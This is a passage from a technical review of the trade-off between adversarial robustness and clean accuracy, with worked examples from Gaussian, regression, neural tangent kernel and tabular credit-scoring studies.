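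Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, works out when unequal variances cost accuracy. A linear transformer is a simplified version of the network behind language models. It reads a set of labelled examples together with a new case, and classifies the new case without any change to its own weights. In Kumano's setting, the network trains on many tasks that share one Gaussian structure, rotated at random for each task. With unlimited tasks and examples, a deep enough network acts as a linear classifier with weights

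w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within each group. The number τ is zero for standard training and grows with the attack radius. For uncorrelated features, the formula is simply wⱼ = μⱼ/(vⱼ + τ), where vⱼ is the variance of feature j. Adding τ to every variance makes most difference to the features that vary least.

Kumano proves that adversarial training then lowers clean accuracy, however much data there is, if the group means differ along directions with at least two different variances. If all those directions have the same variance, τ rescales every weight equally and clean accuracy does not fall, as in the earlier ℓ2 example.

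A two-feature example shows how large the loss can be. The groups are equally common, feature A has means of ±1 and variance 1, and feature B has means of ±0.4 and variance 0.04. We set τ = 1, which corresponds to a radius of τ‖w‖₂.

- Standard training gives the weights 1/1 = 1 and 0.4/0.04 = 10. Clean accuracy is Φ((1 + 4)/√(1 + 0.04 × 100)) = Φ(2.24) ≈ 98.7%.
- Adversarial training gives the weights 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.4/1.04 ≈ 0.385. Their ℓ2 length is 0.631, so this is also the radius. Clean accuracy is Φ((0.5 + 0.154)/√(0.25 + 0.04 × 0.148)) = Φ(1.29) ≈ 90.2%.

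Feature B separates the groups well because it varies so little, but its means are only 0.8 apart, and an attacker can shift it by most of that distance. Robust accuracy at this radius is 27.5% for standard training and 69.4% for adversarial training, calculated by subtracting 0.631‖w‖₂ from each numerator.

The theorem assumes Gaussian tasks with a shared mean and covariance, and a radius below ‖μ‖₂. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but results varied between runs by nearly 4 points, so this drop could be due to chance.

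### Does the attack change the true odds?

In all of these examples, the attack changes the odds that the features imply. In the example with 10,000 weak features, those features add 2η times their sum to the log-odds of repayment. For someone who will repay, this contribution averages 2η²d = 18 before the attack and −18 after it. A lender who treated the altered features as unaltered would reasonably expect that person to default.

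The most accurate classifier bases its decisions only on the odds of each outcome given the input, so a change to the input that leaves those odds the same can't flip its decisions. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to be as accurate as possible, adversarial training can therefore lower clean accuracy only by defending against changes that do alter the odds. There may still be good reason to defend against such changes. For example, a loan applicant who falsifies a debt figure changes the odds of repayment that the application implies, but not their actual chance of repaying.

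With limited data, the trained weights differ from the true weights w⋆, so a change to the input can flip the model's decision even if it leaves the true score w⋆·x untouched. Vilucchio and colleagues show that such a change acts only through the part of the trained weights perpendicular to w⋆. For an ℓ2 attack, the change must therefore be 1/√(1 − m²) times as long as an unrestricted one to flip the same decision, where m is the correlation between the trained and true weights. This factor is 2.3 when m = 0.9 and 7.1 when m = 0.99.

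More training data raises m, and Vilucchio and colleagues find that the error under these harmless-looking changes falls faster than ordinary robust error as data accumulate. Unless the true weights are known to be sparse or to take only certain values, this error stays above zero for any finite sample in their Gaussian model, because even the best possible estimate of w⋆ is slightly off.

The results on unlimited data rest on particular distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looks for a bound that needs hardly any assumptions. For classification, the clean error and robust error of any model must add up to at least the share of people within ε of its decision boundary. This is close to obvious, because an attacker can push anyone that near the boundary to whichever side is wrong. The regression version has more content.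 With half the squared error as the loss, the sum of clean and attacked loss is at least

(1/6) × average of (largest change in the prediction within radius ε)²

For a linear model the largest change is always ε‖w‖\*, so the bound is ε²‖w‖\*²/6. If every accurate model's predictions vary sharply within a distance ε, a robust model must be less accurate. Because the bound is so general, it gives only a minimum for the sum of the two losses, not an estimate of how much clean accuracy adversarial training would lose on a given dataset. Bahmani also warns against reading too much into models where a simple linear predictor is close to optimal, as it is in most of the proofs above.

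### When harmless extra data raise the error

With a finite sample, defending even against changes that don't affect the outcome can reduce accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression without noise in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The true weights predict every outcome exactly, and the permitted changes don't alter the outcome, so the true weights are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Accuracy can still fall because there are more features than training cases. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

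A variant of their three-feature example shows what goes wrong. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the features be uncorrelated with mean zero. The first feature has variance 1 and the second variance 4. The only training case is (0, 0, 1), with outcome 1.

- The smallest weights that fit this case are (0, 0, 1). They are wrong by 1 on the first feature, so the mean squared error on new cases is 1 × 1² + 4 × 0² = 1.
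- Now add an altered copy of the case, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Its true outcome is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as before. To fit both cases, the third weight must be 1 and the other two must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error is 1 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.5² = 1.25.

The added case is correct and brings the weights closer to the true ones. But it determines only the sum of two weights. Splitting that sum evenly puts half of it on the second feature, where a mistake in the weight adds four times as much to the error because the feature varies more. If both variances were 1, the same step would have lowered the error to 0.5.

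Raghunathan and colleagues show that the error cannot rise if all directions have equal variance, or if the training cases and their altered copies together determine every weight. More data would therefore remove this loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew.

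Unlabelled data can help too. In robust self-training, an earlier method, a standard model predicts outcomes for people whose true outcomes are unknown, and robust training then uses these predictions along with the labelled cases. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a linear version of this method. Among all the weights that fit the labelled cases and their altered copies, it selects those that best match the standard model's predictions.

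In the example, the third weight is still 1 and the other two still add up to 1, but training now minimises the average squared disagreement with the standard model, w₁² + 4w₂², instead of the length w₁² + w₂². The solution is (0.8, 0.2, 1), with an error of 0.2² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.20. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this noiseless setting the method's clean error is never higher than the standard model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

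The proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases from the same population, which the method uses to learn that the second feature varies more. Lenders have unlabelled cases from the applicants they turned down, but those people are not a random sample of all applicants. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised clean accuracy to 91.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss, and raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

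### How many training cases per feature?

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate how the loss depends on the amount of data when the outcomes are noisy. Their features are independent standard normal variables, the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise, and the attack is ℓ2. With unlimited data, the best compromise between clean and attacked error always has the true weights multiplied by some factor s between 0 and 1. If the noise and the predictable part of the outcome both have variance 1, the two mean squared errors are:

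clean error = 1 + (1 − s)²

attacked error = clean error + ε²s² + 2√(2/π) × εs × √(clean error)

The second line repeats the three-term formula for linear regression, with the average absolute residual calculated for a normal distribution. If ε = 0.5, an attack can move the true model's prediction by half the standard deviation of the predictable part.

- With the true weights, s = 1. The clean error is 1.00, and the attacked error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 2.05.
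- The attacked error is lowest at s ≈ 0.517. The clean error is then 1 + 0.483² ≈ 1.23, and the attacked error is 1.23 + 0.07 + 0.46 = 1.76.

Adversarial training with unlimited data therefore almost halves every weight here. This would not change any decisions in a classifier with a zero intercept, but in regression it raises the clean error by 23%.

This loss of clean accuracy depends on the noise. Without noise, the clean error is (1 − s)², and the attacked error decreases until s = 1 for any ε below √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the true weights minimize both errors.

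In a finite sample, shrinking the weights can also remove some of the error that sampling noise adds. By a textbook formula, ordinary least squares with n cases and p features has a clean error of about n/(n − p) in these units, where the lowest possible error is 1.0. With two cases per feature the error is 2.0, so sampling noise has added 1.0. With ten cases per feature it has added only about 0.11, so shrinking the weights can reduce the error very little.

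Javanmard and colleagues' curves follow this pattern. With fewer cases than features, clean error falls as ε rises from zero to moderate values. With ten cases per feature, the curve is almost flat at first and then climbs. As the data grow without limit, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off between the two errors, which still includes the permanent loss calculated above. The curves are exact only in the limit where cases and features increase together in a fixed ratio, but simulations with 1,000 features matched them closely.

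Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on MNIST images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. This seems to conflict with the narrowing gap on CIFAR-10, but both results could be true if the gap first opens as training data are added and later closes.

Robust accuracy also takes more data to achieve. In Kumano's setting, one labelled example is enough to get within a fixed margin of the lowest possible clean error. Getting equally close to the lowest possible robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of features, when the attack is nearly as large as the distance from a group's mean to the midpoint between the groups. In that case, going from 100 features to 10,000 would require about ten times as many examples for robust accuracy but no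 more for clean accuracy.

### Can more data make accuracy worse?

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, prove that extra training data can make an adversarially trained model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Their simplest example has N pairs of points in a plane. Each pair has one point from each class, one directly above the other at heights μ and −μ. The boundary can have a different height at each pair. It stays at zero, where it classifies both points correctly, unless the training data move it.

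If the upper point of a pair appears in the training data, training lowers the boundary there to μ − ε to protect the point against a change of size ε. If ε is less than 2μ, the boundary stays above the lower point, and the model still classifies that point correctly. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary falls below the lower point, and the model gets it wrong. Even if both points appear in training, the model can then protect only one of them. Each pair that appears in training therefore produces one error, and the expected error after n training cases is ½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ). With ten pairs, this is 5% after one case and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as n grows. The result holds only if an attack can carry a point past its counterpart in the opposite class.

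Min and colleagues also state a theorem for two Gaussian groups, with the negative margin as the loss and each weight limited to between −W and W. If the attack is weak compared with the feature means, more data always helps. If the attack is somewhat smaller than the means, the clean loss is supposed to fall, then rise, then fall again as data accumulate. If the attack is larger than the means, the clean loss eventually rises.

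The middle case rests on a mistake in the proof. Let u be the average of yx for some feature in the training data. A weight w on this feature has a worst-case average loss of −wu + ε|w|. When u is between 0 and ε, this is lowest at w = 0, in line with soft-thresholding. The proof uses w = −W instead, which is the worst choice available. For example, with u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the loss is 1.5 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 0. With the correct weight, the expected clean loss from a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

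−Wμ × [ Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1 ]

If ε is less than μ, both Φ terms grow with n, so more data always lowers the loss and the middle case disappears. If ε is greater than μ, the first Φ term shrinks to 0 while the second grows to 1. As n grows, the loss falls at first and then climbs back to zero, the loss of a model that ignores the feature. Small samples do better here only because u sometimes exceeds ε by chance, which lets a useful feature keep its weight.

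Simulations in the same paper suggest that other losses may behave differently. For a one-feature classifier with μ = σ = 1 and the share of errors as the loss, the error rose and then fell with more data when the attack size was between 0.7 and 1.0. For a support vector machine with two features, each with mean 1, the test loss rose with more data at an attack size of 0.7. More data may therefore hurt even when the attack is smaller than the feature mean, but no proof covers these cases.

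## Do wide or more flexible networks escape the loss?

A flexible model can draw boundaries that a linear classifier cannot, so it might resist attacks without losing clean accuracy. Flexibility does not help with two Gaussian groups that have the same covariance, because a linear classifier already achieves the highest possible robust accuracy. On other data, it can in principle remove the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy entirely. Training must still find the right boundary, and very wide networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate which one it finds.

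### When only simple classifiers face a trade-off

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes data on which linear classifiers face a severe trade-off but slightly more complex ones face none. Each feature equals the true outcome y (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51, and −y otherwise. An ℓ∞ attack can move every feature by 0.5.

Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to k features and ignores the rest. The attack lowers its margin by 0.5k, so a correct decision survives only if more than three quarters of the k features are right. The binomial distribution then gives these accuracies:

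| Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 101 | 58.0% | below 0.01% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% |

If the classifier rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up, the attack achieves nothing, because a feature moved from 1 to 0.5 is rounded back to 1. With 10,001 features, clean and robust accuracy are both 97.7%.

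Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier on such data stays above a fixed level, no matter how many features there are. For classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, like those in the table, robust error + (clean error)^γ is at least 1 for some constant γ, so the robust error approaches 100% as the clean error approaches zero.

Rounding works here because the features take only two values. A lender's table has some two-valued columns, such as whether the applicant owns a home, but income and debt vary continuously, so rounding doesn't work for them.

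A robust classifier can also exist but take too long to run. In another of Nakkiran's examples, one feature reveals the outcome but is so small that an attack can erase it. The remaining features also determine the outcome, but computing it from them takes exponentially long. A standard classifier uses the first feature and is always right without an attack, but under attack, any classifier that runs in a reasonable time does barely better than guessing.

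### Classes with a gap between them

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea of a gap. Suppose any two possible cases with different outcomes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can measure the distance from a new case to the nearest possible member of each class and choose the closer class. Someone who will repay is at distance 0 from their own class and at least 2r from the other. An attack smaller than r leaves them less than r from their own class and more than r from the other, so the classifier still decides correctly, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 100%.

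Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes in four image collections, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from two of them, and trained networks on each. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, and the accuracies after standard and adversarial training.

| Images | Attack radius | Smallest gap | Clean accuracy, standard → adversarial | Robust accuracy, standard → adversarial |
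|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (smaller network) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.2% → 99.3% | 59.8% → 97.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.9% → 91.7% | 2.7% → 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.8% → 83.5% | 0.0% → 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5% → 90.3% | 7.9% → 82.3% |

The gap is more than twice the attack radius in every dataset, yet three of the four networks lost clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training methods. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Its robust accuracy dropped even more, from 93.5% to 43.5%.

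Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them, narrowed these differences. On SVHN it raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the same version reached only 86.4% clean accuracy, more than 7 points below standard training.

The proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but constructing it requires knowing every possible member of each class. A gap between sampled images is weaker evidence, because unseen images may lie closer together. For loans, it is doubtful that the classes are separated at all. Two borrowers can have identical figures when they apply, and one may later lose her job and default while the other repays. The distance between the classes is then zero, and no classifier can label both borrowers correctly.

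### How far does the most robust boundary move?

When the classes overlap, the most accurate classifier approves wherever repayment is more likely than default. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare its approval region with that of the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy. Both regions can take any shape. The distance between them is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other, within some bounded part of the feature space.

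Morris and colleagues prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the most accurate boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. They assume that the difference between the densities of the two outcomes grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The bounds hold for attacks in any norm, with a suitable definition of "smooth". They also give examples in which the rates cannot be improved.

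The earlier example in which 20% of people repay illustrates the second rate. Its boundary is at 0.693/(1 − ε), where 0.693 is the position without an attack.

- With ε = 0.1 the boundary moves by 0.077, and clean accuracy falls by about 0.04 points.
- With ε = 0.2 it moves by 0.173, and clean accuracy falls by about 0.21 points.

Doubling ε slightly more than doubles the distance but makes the loss of accuracy about five times as large. Near the most accurate boundary, the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so a small shift corrects almost as many decisions as it makes wrong. For small ε, a shift proportional to ε therefore reduces accuracy roughly in proportion to ε².

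The theorem bounds the distance between the boundaries, not clean or robust accuracy. Its constant depends on the data and typically grows with the number of features, so the bound can hold while accuracy falls substantially. The 26-feature example meets the conditions for the smooth case, but its clean accuracy still drops by 12 points at a radius of 0.3.

The finite-sample version requires a number of training cases that grows exponentially with the number of features d, roughly ε^(−2d) in the smooth case, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ cases. Morris and colleagues hope for something closer to ε^(−d), which would still be 10¹⁰ cases. This version also assumes that both outcomes occur throughout the region, the opposite of the gap that Yang and colleagues require. It describes the region that exactly minimises the attacked error on the training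 data, which a network trained with PGD may not find.

### From a wide network to a kernel

To learn what training does find, we need a network whose training we can describe with a formula. We can derive that formula from the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in three steps.

1. Linearise the network. Training starts from random weights θ₀. If the network is very wide, each weight needs to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. The score is then close to f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), where ∇f lists the slope of the score with respect to each weight. This approximation is linear in the weights but can still curve as the features change.
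2. Compare cases. The NTK is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). It measures how much a training step on case x′ changes the score of case x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, as the width grows, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends neither on the random starting weights nor on the training time.
3. Predict by kernel regression. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training cases, k(x) the list of similarities between a new case and each training case, and y the list of outcomes. A network that starts with a score of zero everywhere and trains to the end on squared error predicts f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

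Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, give the kernel for deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Setting the number of hidden layers in their formula to one gives the kernel of a two-layer network:

K(x, x′) = ‖x̃‖ ‖x̃′‖ × [ 2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²) ] / π + 1

Here x̃ is the list of features with a 1 added at the end, lengths are ℓ2 norms, and u is the cosine of the angle between x̃ and x̃′. Divided by π, the expression in square brackets is 2 for inputs in the same direction, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 0 for inputs in opposite directions.

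Suppose there is one feature and two past borrowers, one at x = 1 who repaid (y = 1) and one at x = −1 who defaulted (y = −1). Their extended inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), both have length √2 and are at right angles to each other.

- Each borrower's similarity to themselves is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and their similarity to each other is 2 × 0.318 + 1 = 1.64.
- Solving for K⁻¹y gives a weight of 1/(5 − 1.64) = 0.297 on the borrower who repaid and −0.297 on the one who defaulted.
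- A new applicant at x = 0.5 has similarities of 3.85 and 2.08 to the two borrowers. Her score is 0.297 × (3.85 − 2.08) ≈ 0.53, so the network approves her.

If training stops at time t, the prediction is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−tK))y in suitable units of time, where I is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets starts at zero and grows until the network fits every training case. In the example, the remaining error on both borrowers shrinks as e^(−3.36t). Recourse bounds for wide networks also use this kernel.

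### Adversarial training with a fixed kernel

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new cases declines when adversarial training goes on too long, even though the attacked loss on the training cases keeps falling. Fu and Wang (2023) explain this with the NTK in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*. They replace the attack's fixed radius with a search that follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed time, at a speed they can set for each case.

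With squared error, such an attack multiplies a training case's error by a factor m, which is larger where the score is more sensitive to the features. Training therefore fits that case m times as fast. In the formula for the prediction at time t, a separate time for each case replaces the common t.

In an example with two training cases, each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and m is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Under standard training, both have 61% of their initial error left at t = 0.5. Under adversarial training, the second has 22% left. At t = 5, the second has 0.7% left under standard training and practically none under adversarial training. As t grows, both errors vanish under either method, and the final prediction is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y either way. A network trained adversarially for long enough therefore ends up the same as the standard one, with the same clean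 accuracy and the same lack of robustness.

The proof requires small attacks and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. A more serious limitation is that the gradient of the squared error is zero for a case that the network fits exactly. The attack in this model therefore weakens as training proceeds and eventually stops changing the inputs. An attack with a fixed radius would still find a nearby point with a different score.

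Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, study a fixed, small radius ε. The worst squared error for a case is then about (|r| + ε‖s‖)², where r is the error on the case and s is the slope of the prediction there. This is the same formula as for linear regression, except that the slope now varies from place to place. A flexible function can reduce both terms to zero by passing through every training outcome and being flat at each one.

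A function that is flat at every training case is robust there but must be steeper between cases. Suppose the true relation is the straight line f(x) = x and the training cases are at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, without noise. A line through the outcomes has slope 1 and no error. The flat function must also rise by 1 between neighbouring cases. If it follows the cubic curve 3x² − 2x³ between x = 0 and x = 1, its steepest slope there is 1.5 and its mean squared error is 1/210, or about 0.005.

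In the settings Zhang and Li analyse, adversarial training without a penalty on the function's size likewise gives a higher clean error and a steeper maximum slope than standard kernel regression. With a suitable penalty, both are lower than under standard regression. Early stopping acts much like such a penalty, so both accounts support stopping before the network fits the training data completely. They differ on where unlimited training leads, and Zhang and Li's attack is closer to what people use in practice. Linear regression is a special case because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and can't flatten at chosen points. With more features than cases and a small ℓ2 radius, adversarial linear regression does end at the same weights as standard training.

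Fu and Wang also turned their formula into a training method. It treats each case's final clock reading as an adjustable number and chooses these numbers to minimise the attacked loss on held-out images. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). For the kernel of a three-layer fully connected network, the method raised robust accuracy from 2.8% to 23.5%, compared with 26.9% for adversarial training of an ordinary network of the same depth. For the kernel of a network with three convolutional layers, it raised robust accuracy from 1.3% to 26.8%, compared with 12.6% for adversarial training of the ordinary network. A fixed kernel can therefore support some robustness if training stops before the end, though random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. These comparisons cover only robust accuracy, so they don't show how the method affects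 clean accuracy.

### Can extra width make robustness worse?

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate the effect of width in a simpler network, where the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. This is random-feature regression, and with enough hidden units it too becomes a kernel method. The data and the ℓ2 attack are the same as in Javanmard and colleagues' linear regression. The formula is again exact in the limit, but here the number of hidden units also grows in proportion.

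Without an attack, the error on new cases is lowest with infinitely many hidden units. But with an attack radius of up to 0.5, three training cases per feature and no noise, robust error is lowest at somewhat more than one hidden unit per training case and rises as the network gets wider.

At a radius of 1 or more, an adversarially trained model of any width has a higher robust error than a model that always predicts zero. Simulations with 100 features and 300 training cases matched the calculated curves closely.

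More training cases do not remove the problem. In one setting with a weak attack (ε = 0.1) and at least ten cases per feature, robust error was lowest when the network had fewer hidden units than training cases. Hassani and Javanmard's explanation is that a model that fits every training case exactly need not do well near those cases, and a smaller model's predictions may change more gradually. Their curves for adversarial training show robust error in regression, so they do not establish how width affects the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

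### Networks that stay near their starting weights

The NTK describes networks whose weights barely move during training, which is called lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that such networks are easy to attack. It studies two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units, in which each unit's weights stay within a constant times 1/√m of their random starting values. For inputs of ℓ2 length 1 in d dimensions, a single gradient step of size about 1/√d is enough to flip the decision. With high probability, every such network has a robust error of at least 90% at an attack radius of this order.

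The starting weights determine the size of the attack. In this design, the score of a random network is typically about √(1/2), and its gradient with respect to the features has a length of about √(d/2). To bring the score to zero, an attacker must therefore move the input by roughly √(1/2)/√(d/2) = 1/√d. Lazy training changes the score and the gradient too little to alter this. For an image with 10,000 pixel values, the attack is 1% of the input's length.

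The theorem concerns robust accuracy, and it also holds for adversarial training if the weights stay close to their initial values. Clean accuracy can still be high, because other results guarantee that lazy networks learn well from unaltered data. Under that condition, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy without making the network robust.

For applicant data the theorem is much less informative. With 20 features, 1/√d is 22% of the input's length, which is not a small change. The proof also requires the width m to be at least d^2.4 and at most an unspecified constant times exp(d^0.24). With 20 features, the width must therefore be at least 1,300 units and at most 8 times the constant. If the constant were 1, no width would meet both requirements with fewer than about 3 million features.

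The upper limit on width also excludes the infinitely wide networks of Fu and Wang. They object that real inputs do not all have length 1. The calculation above also depends on the starting weights. It does not apply to the networks of Hou and colleagues, who pair every unit with a copy of opposite sign so that both the score and its gradient start at zero.

### What standard training does if it stops early

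Hou and colleagues ask whether a very wide network needs adversarial training. They study standard training in regression, with an ℓ2 attack of radius r and a true function with smoothness s (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it). They measure error as the squared difference between the prediction at the attacked input and the true value at the original input. Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary clean error, so the results cover both clean and adversarial error.

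If s is greater than d/2 and at least 1, and training stops at the right time, the error is at most a constant times

n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + r²

No method can improve on this rate for all functions of the same smoothness. The first term is the usual error from learning from n cases. The second arises because an attack can move the input to a point where the true value is different. The right stopping time depends on n, s and d but not on r, so the same network achieves the best rate with and without an attack. There is therefore no trade-off in rates between clean and robust error here, though the constants could still differ. The result is about predicting numbers rather than classifying people.

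By contrast, a network trained to the end fits the noise in every outcome, which puts a narrow spike in its predictions at each training case. An attacker can move the input to the worst spike within reach. The number of training cases within reach is roughly proportional to nrᵈ, and Hou and colleagues prove that the attacked error is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ). The worst spike tends to be larger when more are within reach, just as the largest of 10 normally distributed noise values averages about 1.5 standard deviations, the largest of 100 about 2.5 and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. More data therefore makes a fully trained network more vulnerable if the radius stays the same.

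They tested this on artificial data and on the ten-feature table of diabetes patients from the linear regression experiments. In every case, at radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the error first fell and then rose as training continued. The later rise was drastic with a single feature. On the diabetes table, the error levelled off at a higher value instead of growing without limit.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about two-layer NTK networks that fit noisy data exactly. Hou and colleagues object that the paper's assumptions about the true function effectively turn the NTK into a linear model.

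### Does the kernel stay fixed in real networks?

All the NTK results above assume that the kernel hardly changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this in both wide and ordinary networks. They first trained wide two-layer networks at a low learning rate, conditions that favour a fixed kernel. For such networks, the kernel predicts vulnerability well. On pictures of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, attacks computed from the kernel alone, without the trained weights, lowered accuracy about as much as attacks on the networks themselves, and eventually brought robust accuracy to 0%.

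The kernel also helps explain why robustness declines as standard training continues. Tsilivis and Kempe split the kernel's predictions into one component per eigenvector of the table K and measured each component's accuracy with and without an attack. The components with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and training fits these first. Many of the components learned later were useful on clean images but failed under attack. However, keeping only the robust components did not produce a good robust classifier, so there is no simple way to filter the vulnerability out of a fixed kernel.

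They then trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings, and the kernel did change. It rotated further and faster under adversarial training than under standard training, meaning that which images the network treated as similar changed more. After a few passes through the data, the kernel almost stopped changing. By the end, its overall size was orders of magnitude smaller than under standard training, and more of its weight was on the 20 largest eigenvalues, where the robust components tend to be.

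Fu and Wang cite a similar experiment by Loo and colleagues (2022), in which the kernel of an ordinary network quickly settled into one that reflects robust features. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) also reports that the kernel changes during adversarial training.

A theory that keeps the starting kernel therefore leaves out an early phase in which a real network seems to acquire much of its robustness. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues observed that robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values. The theory may fit the later phase better, because a kernel that has settled can be treated as fixed. But that kernel would be a product of adversarial training, and no formula gives its values in advance, as one does for the starting kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe measured only networks trained on images, so it remains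 to be measured how much the kernel changes when a network trains on a few dozen columns about loan applicants.

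## How much accuracy is lost on tabular data?

On tables of applicants, patients or transactions, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by a point or two, less than in most of the image experiments. In a few cases it seems to raise accuracy by 14 points, yet the resulting model is useless. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what a trivial model would score on the same table and how large a change to the inputs the training radius allows.

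### The tables

Research on recourse relies heavily on seven public tabular datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that always predicts the larger class.

| Table | Rows | Features | What the model predicts | Class balance | Trivial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census) | 48,842 | 14 | Income above $50,000 a year | 24% yes | 76% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | 70% good | 70% |
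| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | 7,214 | varies by version | New arrest within two years | 45% yes | 55% |
| HELOC (home equity credit lines) | 10,459 | 23 | Payment 90 days late within two years | 52% yes | 52% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 10 | Payment 90 days late within two years | 7% yes | 93% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients (Taiwan, 2005) | 30,000 | 23 | Default in the next month | 22% yes | 78% |
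| California Housing (1990 census) | 20,640 | 8 | Median house value in a district | depends on the cut-off | 50% if cut at the median |

The favorable outcome is the rarer one in Adult and the more common one in most of the credit tables. Papers also number the classes differently. Two studies discussed below use loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The first codes default as 1 and the second codes repayment as 1, so "recall on class 1" means the share of defaulters caught in the first study and the share of good borrowers approved in the second.

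### What accuracy hides

A model that approves everyone in Give Me Some Credit is 93% accurate but catches no defaulters. Accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order when errors have different costs. German Credit assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad risk and 1 to refusing a good one. Approving everyone is 70% accurate and costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per applicant, more than twice the 0.7 cost of refusing everyone, which is only 30% accurate.

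Balanced accuracy avoids part of this problem by averaging the share of defaulters refused and the share of good borrowers approved. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%, whatever the class balance.

### Why no single radius fits a table

Every input to an image classifier is the brightness of a pixel, so a radius of 0.1 means the same thing for every input. The columns of a table have different units, and rescaling them to a common range doesn't make the radius comparable across columns. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) rescales each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1 and uses a radius of 0.1, so the highest income in the table determines how far every borrower's income can move. In the raw Lending Club data, the median income is $64,000 and the highest is $8.7 million, which would make the radius $870,000. The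 paper removes implausible values first, but even if the highest remaining income were $300,000, the radius would be $30,000, almost half the median income.

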